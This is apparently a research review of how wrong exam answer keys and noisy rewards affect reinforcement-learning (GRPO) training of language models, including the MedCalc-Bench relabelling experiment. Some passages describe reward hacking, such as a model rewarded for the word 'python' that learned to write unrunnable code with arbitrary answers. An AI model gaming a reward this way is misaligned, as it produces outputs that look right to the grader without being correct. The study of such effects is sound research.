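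Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, study a simple kind of resampled noise. With some probability q, they reverse the rewards of the whole group, so that 1 becomes 0 and 0 becomes 1. The distance of each reward from the mean changes sign, and the standard deviation stays the same. Each advantage A therefore becomes −A, and its expected value is:

(1 − q) × A + q × (−A) = (1 − 2q) × A

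For any q below one half, the expected advantage still has the right sign. Suppose the key in the example is correctly C and q is 20%. Each C rollout then has an expected advantage of 0.6 × 0.58, or about +0.35. In ten passes, about eight updates would favour C and two would count against it. If the key were wrongly B, every update in which a rollout chose B would favour B. More passes average out the random errors more reliably, but add to the effect of the wrong key.

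Reversed rewards and a wrong key also have different effects within a single update. If the correct key is C, reversing the rewards would reward both A and B. A wrong key of B rewards only B, so the policy has one consistent wrong answer to learn.

Plesner and colleagues say their controlled experiments do not model persistent errors, so the tolerance they found for resampled noise does not carry over to a wrong key. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) makes the same distinction for programming tasks, where a faulty set of tests keeps accepting the same wrong programs.

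*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic grading errors by what they depend on. Random errors depend only on whether the response is correct, so their rate stays constant during training. Systematic errors depend on the question and the response, and their rate can change as the model learns to trigger or avoid them. A wrong key is systematic in this sense because it accepts a particular wrong answer to a particular question.

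### Why an average error rate is misleading

A false positive is an incorrect response that earns the reward, and a false negative is a correct response that doesn't. Several analyses combine the two rates into one number:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

When errors in the key are random, a correct response earns the reward with probability 1 − false negative rate, and an incorrect one with probability equal to the false positive rate. The difference between these probabilities, J, measures how much of the learning signal is left. Dividing J by the standard deviation of the rewards gives the expected gap in advantage between correct and incorrect responses.

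Rad and colleagues conclude that the policy improves if J is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. Their model has no penalty for moving away from a reference policy, and in it a positive J below 1 slows learning but doesn't lower the final accuracy. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, include the penalty and find that random errors do lower the final accuracy, because the weaker reward moves the policy less far from the reference.

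As Gupta and Joshi explain, this use of J assumes that errors depend only on whether the response is correct. Fixed wrong keys break that assumption. Suppose 30 of 1,000 keys are wrong, and the policy answers every question as in the example, choosing the correct option 75% of the time and each of two wrong options 12.5% of the time. The pooled false negative rate is 3%, because the 30 wrong keys reject every correct answer. The pooled false positive rate is 1.5%, because those keys accept half of the incorrect answers to their questions. J is therefore 0.955, which would predict slightly slower learning on all 1,000 questions.

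But 970 of the questions have no reward errors, so J is 1 for each of them. On the other 30, the false negative rate is 100% and the false positive rate is 50%, so J is −0.5. On their own, those 30 questions would train the policy towards the wrong answer, and the high average would hide this.

Calculating J separately for each question gives the right direction. J is zero for an inactive wrong key, because the false positive rate is zero, and negative for an active one. But calculating it requires knowing which keys are wrong, and its value changes as the policy moves from other wrong answers to the recorded one. El Mansouri and colleagues allow the error rates to vary by question, but their analysis of the final accuracy assumes a positive J, which no question with a wrong key has. Zhu and Kang object to corrections based on estimated error rates because real labelling errors depend on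 the question and are hard to predict.

### How sound questions can offset bad ones

All questions update the same weights, so training on one can change the answers to another. If the policy learns which antibiotics are safe in pregnancy from a question with a correct key, it may also answer a related question correctly, even if that question's key is wrong.

Yang and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems, half of which had wrong labels. Early in training, the model's most common answer became correct more often on both the correctly and the wrongly labelled problems. Later, accuracy kept rising on the correctly labelled problems but fell behind on the wrongly labelled ones. They call the shared early improvement "early correctness coherence" and give a theorem stating conditions under which it should occur.

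The theorem follows the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the correct answer and that of the wrong label. If this quantity rises, the correct answer is gaining on the wrong one. It assumes that:

- The correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong label.
- On average, making the correct answer more likely on a sound question also makes it more likely on a wrongly labelled one. The theorem calls the strength of this link γ and requires it to be positive.
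- The share of wrong labels is below a critical value, ρ_c.
- The policy samples enough rollouts for reliable advantages, the updates are small, and clipping has no effect.

The critical share is:

ρ_c = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

Here G_c and G_n are the average absolute advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled questions, respectively. Below ρ_c, correct answers become more likely relative to the wrong labels during the early phase. Above it, a companion theorem predicts that the model will come to favour the wrong labels.

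The benefit can fade as the policy learns the right keys. For rewards of 0 and 1, the average size of the advantages is 2√(p(1 − p)). If the policy matches 75% of the right keys and 12.5% of the wrong ones, G_c is about 0.87 and G_n about 0.66. With γ at 0.1, the critical share is then about 12%. Once the policy matches 99% of the right keys, G_c falls to about 0.20, and the critical share falls to about 3% if the policy still matches 12.5% of the wrong keys. By then the policy has little left to learn from the sound questions, so they offset less of the damage.

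The value of γ is invented, and nobody appears to have measured it for medical or legal exams. It may well be lower there than in mathematics, where one method can solve many problems. Learning the right dose of one drug is little help in answering a question about the side effects of another. Questions that depend on the same fact should be more strongly linked, but this can also do harm if several keys contain the same outdated recommendation.

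The formula may overstate the danger from isolated mistakes, because it assumes that training on one wrong label affects every other wrongly labelled question as much as its own. Unrelated copying errors would probably not reinforce each other like that. A common misconception is a more serious problem for the theorem, because the model may already be more likely to give the wrong answer than the correct one, and the first condition then fails.

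### When repeated passes favour memorising

From a question with a correct key, the policy can learn a fact or method that also works on other questions. An isolated wrong key usually conflicts with what the policy learns from the rest of the set, so the policy can match it reliably only by recognising that particular question. Each extra pass through the training set gives the policy another chance to learn to do this.

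As the policy solves more of the sound questions, wrong keys can account for a larger share of the questions that affect training. A question drops out of the update when all its rollouts match the key, but a question with a wrong key can still produce mixed rewards. Suppose 29 keys in 1,000 are wrong, 90% of the 971 sound questions no longer produce mixed rewards, and two-thirds of the questions with wrong keys still do. About 97 sound questions and 19 with wrong keys remain, so 16% of the questions that affect training now have wrong keys.

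DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward and samples more questions to replace them. In such a late phase, it would therefore fill whole batches with this mixture.

The effect of a wrong key also depends on how easily the model memorises. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems after replacing some labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. A small Llama model's training reward rose almost as fast with corrupted labels as with clean ones, which suggests that the model was memorising the corrupted labels. Once a policy has fully memorised a wrong key, every rollout matches it and the question produces no further training signal. The training reward then looks perfect, so it can't be used to detect the error.

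In another of their experiments, the same Llama model trained on only eight correctly labelled problems and came close to its highest reward after 55 steps, having used each problem about 440 times. The medical runs of Liu, Zhang and their colleagues used each question ten times at most, so the policy had far less opportunity to memorise individual keys. The policy needs less repetition to learn a wrong key that matches an existing misconception, because it already tends to give that answer.

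### Reasoning that leads to the wrong answer

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so it rewards the reasoning as well as the answer letter. Suppose the key for the question about the pregnant patient with a urinary infection were ciprofloxacin (C) instead of nitrofurantoin. A rollout might reach that answer by stating that ciprofloxacin is the safest choice in pregnancy. The update would make both that claim and the letter C more likely, and would make the arguments for nitrofurantoin less likely.

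The probability of phrases that appear in all the rollouts changes relatively little, because the positive and negative advantages roughly cancel. The update mainly strengthens whatever distinguishes the rollout that matches the wrong key, which could be a false claim about a drug, a misread symptom or a sudden change of answer at the end.

Some of these changes can affect other questions. A false claim about a drug's safety could change the model's advice to many patients, while a tendency to choose a certain letter on one recognised question would do little harm elsewhere. The harm from a wrong key therefore depends partly on how the policy reached the recorded answer, which the reward does not measure.

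Response length also affects the update. The version of GRPO that Plesner and colleagues describe averages over the tokens in each response, so a 50-token response that goes straight to the recorded answer gets ten times as much weight per token as a 500-token response with the same advantage. If the key is wrong, this favours short, unsupported answers over long attempts to justify the error.

Rahman and colleagues also found that models whose training reward levelled off quickly often reached the rewarded answer through reasoning that didn't support it. If the key wrongly listed B instead of C, a rollout could argue correctly for C and then answer B. The update would reinforce this mismatch between argument and answer. It would also make the correct argument in that rollout more likely, while making similar arguments from rollouts that ended with C less likely.

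Egashira and colleagues rewarded a model for any response to an arithmetic problem that contained the word "python", whether or not the answer was right. The model learned to write Python-like code that it could not run and then give an arbitrary number as the answer, rather than just adding the word to its usual working. A wrong exam key is harder to exploit because it rewards one answer to one question, so no single trick works on every question. But if many wrong keys in a set fit the same false rule, the model can earn rewards on all of them by learning that rule.

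## What have training experiments with wrong labels shown?

Models trained on wrong labels (incorrect recorded answers) end up less accurate than models trained on right ones, and the loss grows with the share of wrong labels. Two studies trained models on mathematics problems with 10% of the labels wrong. One found a loss of about 1.5 percentage points in accuracy, and the other's results suggest a loss of about 6. Two papers from 2025 seemed to show instead that models could learn almost as well when many or all of their rewards were wrong. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in which wrong answers earned the reward, which model the researchers trained and how long they trained it.

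### Large gains from wrong answers

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, with several rewards. Before training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table shows its gain with each reward after 300 steps of GRPO.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
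| Matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching a supposedly wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance alone, for half of all responses | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

To obtain wrong labels, Shao and colleagues labeled each training problem with the model's most common answer and kept only the problems where that answer differed from the dataset's. Every label was therefore an answer the model already tended to give, although some later turned out to be correct.

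Since random rewards worked nearly as well as correct answers, most of the gain can't have come from learning which answers were right. Shao and colleagues traced much of it to the model's existing habit of writing Python code as part of its working, even though it could not run the code. The share of responses containing code rose from 65% before training to more than 90% afterwards. In the run with wrong labels, the model switched from prose to code on 129 of the 500 test problems, and its accuracy on those rose from 22.5% to 77.5%, which accounts for about three-fifths of the total gain. Without any training, making the model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points.

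Code explained only part of the gain. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response containing Python, wrong labels still produced the same gain on MATH-500, but a smaller one on harder tests. They suggest two other reasons. Many of the wrong labels were close to the right answers, so the reward often went to mostly sound reasoning. A response must also give a clear final answer to match any label, so wrong labels partly reward good format.

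Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, the limit that GRPO puts on how far a token's probability can move in one update. They calculate that clipping tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often, even when the rewards carry no information. Gupta and Joshi, in their survey of 58 studies, treat this explanation as unsettled because another study found clipping's effect too small to matter.

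The model may also have seen the test problems before. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination. AIME 2025, a US school competition, avoids this problem because its questions are newer than the models. On that test, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

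### Reversing the reward on 40% of questions

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) corrupted the rewards rather than the labels. On a random share of questions, they reversed the reward for every response, so that right answers scored 0 and wrong ones scored 1. With 40% of questions reversed, the general-purpose model Qwen-2.5-7B peaked at 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without any reversals. With 50% reversed, the rewards no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and training failed.

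Lv and colleagues' model started at 5%, but Shao and colleagues measured what appears to be the same model at 41.6% on the same test before training, presumably because they prompted it differently. More than half of the improvement that Lv and colleagues report may therefore come from learning to present answers in the expected form. The loss of under 4 points from reversed rewards is small compared with the gain from 5%, but it is about a ninth of the gain from 41.6%.

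In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded the model for using 40 stock phrases, such as "First I need to". The model reached 70.21%, but then its responses grew so long that they were cut off, and its score fell. As in Shao and colleagues' experiments, most of the improvement required no information about which answers were right.

Lv and colleagues also show only the first 150 training steps, because scores had levelled off by then. With batches of 128, those steps cover at most about 19,200 of the 57,000 training problems. If the problems came up in the usual shuffled order, the model had seen each one no more than once and had no chance to memorise a wrong answer. A model has far more opportunity to do so in a medical run that goes through its questions ten times.

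### Why other models did worse

When Shao and colleagues trained Llama and OLMo models in the same way, wrong labels mostly left scores flat or lowered them, and OLMo2 improved substantially only with correct answers. Lv and colleagues likewise found that Llama-3.1-8B tolerated reversed rewards poorly, and Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

The best evidence on why models differ comes from Rahman and colleagues, who used the model's own most frequent wrong answers as the wrong labels. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science, which their pretraining covered well. Once half of the labels were wrong, Qwen did worse on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining text, and Llama did worse on mathematics. After extra pretraining on mathematics, followed by training on worked solutions, a Llama model could also improve despite wrong labels.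 Tolerance of wrong labels therefore seems to depend more on how well a model's earlier training covered the subject and whether its reasoning supports its answers than on who made it.

### Removing the right answers from the wrong labels

Zhu and Kang checked 20 random labels from the wrong-label dataset that Shao and colleagues had built and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several right answers but the dataset listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had marked a right answer wrong because it was written in a different form.

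They then filtered the whole set:

1. GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, listed every correct answer it could find for each problem.
2. A program compared each supposedly wrong label with that list.
3. GPT-5 looked for matches that the program had missed.
4. Zhu and Kang inspected 100 of the judgements by hand, improved the instructions to GPT-5, and repeated the process with a fresh sample. The final sample contained no errors, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

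The filter removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems. Some of the removed labels may have been wrong, because GPT-5 Pro could have listed an incorrect answer that happened to match. Removing them would only have made the set smaller. The 8 in 20 found in the first sample is well above 16.4%. That sample could have been an unlucky draw, or the filter may have missed some right labels.

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the filtered labels, going through the problems three times with 16 rollouts each. Accuracy was 9.0 points lower than with correct labels on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another US competition. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in a box.

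The two papers found more similar losses from wrong labels than their titles suggest. On MATH-500, models trained on wrong labels scored 5 points lower than models trained on correct ones in Shao and colleagues' experiment, and 9 points lower in Zhu and Kang's. The results conflict more on how wrong labels compare with the format reward. Models trained on wrong labels scored about 10 points higher than models trained with the format reward in the first study, but no higher in the second.

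Zhu and Kang attribute the earlier result to the right answers among the wrong labels. That is plausible, but they don't report a run on the unfiltered labels in their own set-up, so other differences between the studies, such as the length of training, may have contributed. Their wrong-label run peaked at around step 200 and then got worse, while the run with correct labels kept improving until about step 600. Stopping after 300 steps, as Shao and colleagues did, would probably have made the wrong labels look better.

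The training records suggest that training reinforced mistakes the model already made. It earned 149% more reward on average with wrong labels than with correct ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. Its responses also became shorter. When it had several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model, by up to 6.1 points.

Labels chosen at random, such as a whole number from 1 to 1,000, did even more damage and left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. A model should rarely produce such a label, but in a set with no right labels, these few accidental matches provide the only training signal, because a label that none of the model's answers match has no effect under GRPO. Each accidental match also gets a very large advantage. If most of the labels were right, these matches would probably matter much less.

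Zhu and Kang also varied the share of wrong labels. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A difference of 1.5 points could be chance on tests this small, but accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, which is better evidence than any single comparison.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) gives further evidence that wrong labels do harm beyond taking the place of useful ones. The experiment used the model's own majority answers as labels. Accuracy improved at first and then collapsed, but it remained stable in a run that masked the wrong labels and kept the right ones. The collapse was probably more severe than a fixed answer key would cause, because the majority answers got worse as the model did.

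### Human errors in database queries

Zhu and Kang's second experiment is closer to an exam answer key than their first, because people made the errors. They took 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset in which a model turns a question in ordinary language into a database query. One researcher proposed a correction where a task needed one, a second checked it, and another settled disagreements. They corrected 372 of the 600 tasks, or 62%.

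They then trained five models on the original tasks and on the corrected ones, going through each set ten times. The models had between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), making them far larger than those in the other experiments. On a test set with corrected answers, the models scored between 5.7 and 12.1 points lower after training on the original tasks than after training on the corrected ones.

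This is strong evidence that persistent human errors do harm, and not only in Qwen models, since the five models included Llama and DeepSeek models. But 62% is far above any plausible error rate for a medical exam. If the drop in scores were proportional to the error rate, 3 to 10% of wrong labels would lower scores by roughly 0.3 to 2 points. The same small team also corrected all the training tasks, so part of the benefit may have come from more consistent conventions.

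### Results at lower error rates

Yang and colleagues compared active and inactive wrong labels at five error rates. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with eight rollouts each. The inactive labels were strings that the model was very unlikely to produce. Each active label was a wrong answer the model had just given, so it was always active but could change from one pass to the next.

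The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests, and separately on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA.

| Share of wrong labels | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | GPQA Diamond, inactive | GPQA Diamond, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.8 | 24.8 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 37.4 | 30.3 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 29.8 | 25.3 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 28.8 | 24.7 |
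| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 26.3 | 24.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 27.3 | 12.6 |

Every run included some wrong labels, so the table doesn't directly show how much they lower scores. The run with 10% inactive labels is a reasonable substitute for a run without wrong labels, because it amounts to training on 720 sound problems and wasting some computing time on the other 80. Compared with that run, the run with 10% active labels scored 6.3 points lower in mathematics and 7.1 points lower on GPQA Diamond.

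That is about four times the loss Zhu and Kang found in mathematics at the same error rate, and several differences could explain the gap. Yang and colleagues' wrong labels were always active, whereas a fixed wrong answer is inactive when the model doesn't produce it. Their training set was also much smaller, so each correctly labeled problem had to offset more.

Chance may have contributed too. In a separate run with 4,000 problems, half of them with inactive wrong labels, the model scored 40.5 in mathematics. It had 2,000 sound problems, yet it did worse than the model that had 720. Wasting half of every batch may explain some of this, but two runs of the same experiment could plausibly differ by several points. But the gap between active and inactive labels recurred in other models. At 50% wrong labels, it was 6.3 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and 6.1 for a Llama-based reasoning model.

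### A small test on expert science questions

Of these experiments, only the one by Plesner and colleagues trained a model on expert multiple-choice questions. They trained Qwen3 8B on 250 GPQA questions and tested it on the 198 in GPQA Diamond, which they kept out of training. To add noise, they picked a new random set of questions on every pass and reversed all the rewards for those questions.

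| Training rewards | Best accuracy on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.540 |
| No added noise | 0.600 |
| 5% reversed | 0.604 |
| 30% reversed | 0.603 |

The noise made no visible difference, but the test was too small to rule out a substantial effect. With 198 questions, an accuracy of 0.600 has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, which is larger than the whole gain from training. Plesner and colleagues ran each setting once and reported the best checkpoint, and they describe the experiment as preliminary. The run without added noise also relied on GPQA's published answers, some of which may be wrong.

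Their main experiments used programming problems, with several runs for most settings. Reversing the rewards for 20% of the groups lowered performance by less than 1 point on average, with an interval from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reversing 30% lowered it by about 2 points, and reversing 40% lowered it substantially.

Other kinds of error did more damage. With 10% noise, reversing the reward of individual responses lowered the score by about 2 points, while reversing whole groups barely changed it. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a small language model that predicted whether each program would pass. The model trained this way finished at 0.652, compared with 0.884 when the tests were run, even though the reward from the small model kept rising. The small model's mistakes depended on the program it was judging, so they would not average out, just as the errors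 in a wrong answer key would not.

### How much disagreement remains

The table sets out the experiments most relevant to exam keys. Losses are in percentage points, compared with clean rewards except where noted.

| Experiment | Wrong share | Same error each time? | Answer format | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang, mathematics | 10% | Yes | Free-form | 1.5 |
| Zhu and Kang, database queries | 62% | Yes | Query | 5.7–12.1 |
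| Yang and colleagues, mathematics | 10% | No, it follows the model's mistakes | Free-form | About 6, compared with inactive labels |
| Lv and colleagues, mathematics | 40% | Questions probably used at most once | Free-form | 3.8 |
| Plesner and colleagues, programming | 20% | No, redrawn | Program | Under 1 |
| Plesner and colleagues, science | 5% and 30% | No, redrawn | Multiple choice | None visible |

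Gupta and Joshi conclude that the most prominent conflict comes from comparing different kinds of noise. Lv, Plesner and their colleagues reversed rewards at random, while Zhu and Kang used wrong labels that followed the model's own errors. The table supports this conclusion, since randomly reversing 20 to 40% of rewards lowered scores by less than 4 points, but 10% active wrong labels may have lowered them by 6.

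The type of noise does not explain every difference between the studies. Zhu and Kang used the same base model and source of wrong labels as Shao and colleagues, but the two groups disagreed about whether those labels were better than a format reward. The most likely reasons are that Zhu and Kang removed right answers and that the two groups trained for different lengths of time. The type of noise also does not fully explain why Yang and colleagues' results imply a much larger loss at 10% noise than Zhu and Kang's do.

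The evidence also covers few models and subjects. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Any result from Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 may be distorted if the model's earlier training data included the problems.

### Which experiments resemble a medical or law exam?

A typical medical or law set is multiple choice, might have wrong keys for 3 to 10% of its questions, and uses the same keys on every training pass. None of the experiments in the table has all three features.

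Zhu and Kang's run with 10% wrong labels is probably the closest match to keys that record a common misconception, because the model already tends to give the recorded answer. Yang and colleagues' active labels are a harsher version of the same case. Their results for inactive labels are less relevant, because most wrong multiple-choice keys are active. The database experiment has the most realistic errors but far too many of them. Plesner and colleagues' result on GPQA involves similar questions to exams, but it is weak evidence that exam errors are harmless, because random reversals resemble an unreliable grader more than a wrong key.

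Keys with copying errors fall in between, because a capable model may rarely choose the option recorded in the key. None of these experiments tested the most common defect in MMLU's professional law subject, where a question has two correct options but the key lists only one.

The large gains that Shao, Lv and their colleagues saw despite bad rewards may not carry over either. Their models already had useful ways of solving mathematics problems, and almost any reward brought these out. A question about which drug to give in pregnancy depends more on a particular fact, and a model that doesn't know the fact can't recover it by writing code or working in clearer steps.

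If accuracy falls roughly in proportion to the share of wrong keys, the two mathematics studies imply a loss of about 0.5 to 2 percentage points when 3% of keys are wrong and 1.5 to 6 points when 10% are. These are rough guesses for exams, because both ranges come from free-form problems and small models. The smaller losses would also be hard to detect. A model that scores 80% on MedQA's 1,273 test questions has a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 points, and any mistakes that the test keys share with the training keys would hide part of the loss.

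## What happened when a model was trained on uncorrected and corrected medical labels?

A small model trained on recomputed medical labels matched physicians' answers on 51.9% of a set of disputed questions, compared with 38.4% for an identical model trained on the original labels. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, ran this experiment after estimating that at least 27% of the test labels in a widely used medical dataset were wrong or had no computable answer. Before training, the model had matched the physicians on only 28% of the disputed questions, so even the original labels helped. On other test sets, the recomputed labels gave an advantage of only about one percentage point.

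### How MedCalc-Bench got its labels

The dataset, *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), tests whether a model can compute the values doctors use to assess patients. Each question gives a patient note and asks for one value, such as a stroke-risk score or an estimate of kidney function. The questions cover 55 calculators from MDCalc, a website popular with doctors. Nineteen calculators add up points and 36 use an equation. A points score must match the label exactly, while most equation results can be up to 5% off.

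Unlike the exam keys in earlier sections, most of these labels came from a language model and a set of scripts:

1. GPT-3.5 matched public patient notes to suitable calculators.
2. GPT-4 extracted the values that each calculator needed. According to Khandekar and colleagues, one person with a medical background checked and corrected them.
3. A script for each calculator turned the values into an answer.

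For 21 calculators this process found no usable notes, so the team filled in templates or wrote notes by hand.

Errors could enter at every step. One test question asks for the albumin-corrected anion gap, which helps doctors work out why a patient's blood is too acidic. The formula is:

sodium − (chloride + bicarbonate) + 2.5 × (4 − albumin)

The patient's sodium was 136, chloride 101 and bicarbonate 5, so the anion gap before correction was 30. The note gives no albumin level. GPT-4 apparently used the haemoglobin level, 17.1, instead, and the script returned 30 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75. An albumin level of 17.1 is physically impossible, but −2.75 still got into the published test set as the label.

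In another case, the error was in the script, which counted one value twice when calculating the Glasgow Coma Scale, a rating of consciousness that adds scores for a patient's eye, verbal and motor responses. In a third case, the question made no sense because it required a sodium level corrected for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. The script applied the formula anyway and returned 139.392.

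A faulty script can produce wrong labels for every patient it applies to, while a misread value affects only one label. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, compared all 55 scripts with their clinical sources and found more than 20 faults. In one script, a misspelt variable name removed the points for liver disease from every patient who had it. A model can learn a repeated error like that as a general rule, but it can't do so with an isolated copying error in an exam key.

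### Three rounds of checking

Ye and colleagues first ran an automated audit to see whether the labels needed closer review. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, was given each test question with its label, the extracted values and a description of the scoring rule, and could search the web. It checked each label five times, and a label counted as a likely error if at least four of the checks found it wrong. The audit flagged 279 of the 1,047 labels (26.6%), spread over 40 of the 55 calculators. A physician on the team reviewed seven of the flagged labels and agreed with the model on all of them, but with so few cases the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 65%.

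Seeing a label can bias the checker, so in the second round Gemini worked from the note and the question alone. It could run code as well as search, and could answer "unknown" if the note lacked the information it needed. Ye and colleagues accepted an answer if at least four of five runs agreed, or if three agreed and another came close. This produced new labels for 887 questions. The new label differed from the original by more than 5% on 220 of them and was "unknown" on another 66. Those 286 questions make up 27.3% of the test set.

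In the third round, three physicians from the team worked out the answers to 50 questions on which the two labels strongly disagreed. Each question went to one physician, who usually answered it without seeing either label.

| Compared with the physician's answer | Original labels | Recomputed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Matches out of 50 | 10 | 37 |
| Share (95% interval) | 20% (11–33%) | 74% (60–84%) |
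| Average relative difference | 72.7% | 20.1% |

The recomputed labels were clearly better on these questions, but about a quarter of them still did not match. The comparison was slightly lenient because it accepted a one-point difference on whole-number scores below 20.

Ye and colleagues treat 27.3% as a minimum error rate because it excludes any errors among the 160 questions without a consensus. But it includes every question where the two labels differed, and the physicians sided with the original label in 10 of 50 such cases. If the same share held for all 286 questions where the labels differed, about 229 of the original labels, or 22% of the test set, would be wrong, not counting any errors among the 160.

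Some of the disagreements may come from missing instructions. The physicians often noted that a patient's condition changed over weeks and that the question didn't say which day to score. Khandekar and colleagues had told the models they tested to use values from the first day of admission, but the instructions for recomputing the labels left out that rule. An original label could therefore be right under the dataset's convention and still be counted as an error.

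Other answers depend on which guideline applies. To compare opioid doses, doctors convert them to an equivalent dose of morphine. For a daily methadone dose of 70 mg, the conversion factor of 12 in older US guidance gives 840 mg of morphine, while the factor of 4.7 in current guidance gives 329 mg. Some US states still appear to use the older factor.

An earlier paper, *From Scores to Steps* (2025), found fewer bad labels. It reviewed the test set by hand, had a board-certified clinician re-examine the questionable entries, and removed 108 of 1,048 (10.3%). The review looked for obsolete or inconsistent entries and otherwise accepted the original labels, so it probably missed many wrong numbers that looked plausible.

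### Two copies of the same model

For the training experiment, Ye and colleagues recomputed labels for about half of the training questions and kept the 4,593 on which the runs agreed. They then used GRPO to train two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. One copy was rewarded for matching the original labels and the other for matching the recomputed ones. The questions, their order, the prompts and all other settings were the same.

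The model produced eight responses per question, and each response earned 0.1 for a readable answer and 0.9 for a correct one. Like Dr. GRPO, Ye and colleagues' version of the algorithm left out the division by the standard deviation, which reduced the influence of labels the model rarely matched. Training ran for about 300 steps of 256 questions each, so each label was used about 17 times. That was more than in the medical runs described earlier, and it gave the model many chances to learn persistent errors.

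Not every wrong label would have affected the model. A policy would rarely produce an anion gap of −2.75, so a label like that would usually be inactive. The sodium label is more likely to be active, because a policy that applies the formula without noticing the low blood sugar gets exactly 139.392. Wrong labels for point-based scores are often active too, because these scores have few possible values and ordinary mistakes will sometimes match the label.

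The table shows accuracy after training. Ranges cover two settings for how randomly the model picks its words, and differences are subject to rounding.

| Test set | Marked against | Original labels | Recomputed labels | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 disputed questions | Physicians' answers | 38.4% | 51.9% | 13.5 |
| 887 test questions | Recomputed labels | 62.6% | 71.4% | 8.7 |
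| MedQA | Its own key | 78.2% | 78.4–79.2% | 0.2–1.0 |
| MedCalc-Bench v1.2 | Revised labels | 62.9–63.0% | 63.1–64.1% | 0.2–1.1 |
| MedCalc-Bench Verified | Revised labels | 61.6–62.3% | 63.0–64.2% | 1.4–1.9 |

This is the most direct evidence so far that bad medical labels make a trained model worse, because the two runs differed only in their labels. Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with nine combinations of learning rate and penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training on the recomputed labels worked better each time, so the direction of the effect is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

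### Why the size of the advantage is uncertain

The 13.5-point advantage has a published 95% interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points, but it comes from only 50 questions, so it amounts to about seven questions. An interval that narrow can only reflect how much the scores varied between checkpoints late in training, and doesn't account for how much the result might change with another 50 questions. A single model's accuracy on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 points.

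The result on the 50 questions also overstates the effect on a typical question, because Ye and colleagues chose questions whose labels disagreed. If the 13.5-point advantage held for all 286 questions with conflicting labels, and the two models did equally well on the other 601, the advantage over all 887 would be 13.5 × 286/887, or about 4 points.

The measured advantage on those 887 questions was twice as large, probably in part because of how they were marked. The same Gemini procedure produced both the test labels and the better set of training labels. If Gemini consistently misread a scoring rule, a model trained on its labels could learn the same misreading and be marked correct for it on the test. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that running Gemini five times would not catch such a mistake.

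The option to answer "unknown" could account for much of the rest. The original labels always gave a value, so training on them never rewarded the model for answering "unknown" when a question had no answer. About 6% of the recomputed labels were "unknown", as were 66 of the 887 test labels. If one model got all 66 right and the other got none, that alone would produce a 7.4-point advantage. The actual contribution was probably smaller, but the published averages do not separate these questions from the others.

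The same problem may affect the 50 disputed questions, because Ye and colleagues ranked an "unknown" label as the largest possible disagreement. Recognising an unanswerable question is a useful skill for a medical model, but multiple-choice exams rarely offer "unknown" as an option, so this part of the benefit would not carry over to correcting an exam key.

On the two later versions of MedCalc-Bench, the advantage shrank to between 0.2 and 1.9 points. This is the hardest result to explain, because both versions test the same skill, although about 70% of the test questions in v1.2 are new. Ye and colleagues suggest that a small model has limited capacity to transfer what it learned. Some of the revised labels may also still contain the old errors, which would favour the model trained on the uncorrected labels. Krohn-Grimberghe traced ten faulty labels in the Verified version to the script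 for APACHE II, a severity score for intensive-care patients.

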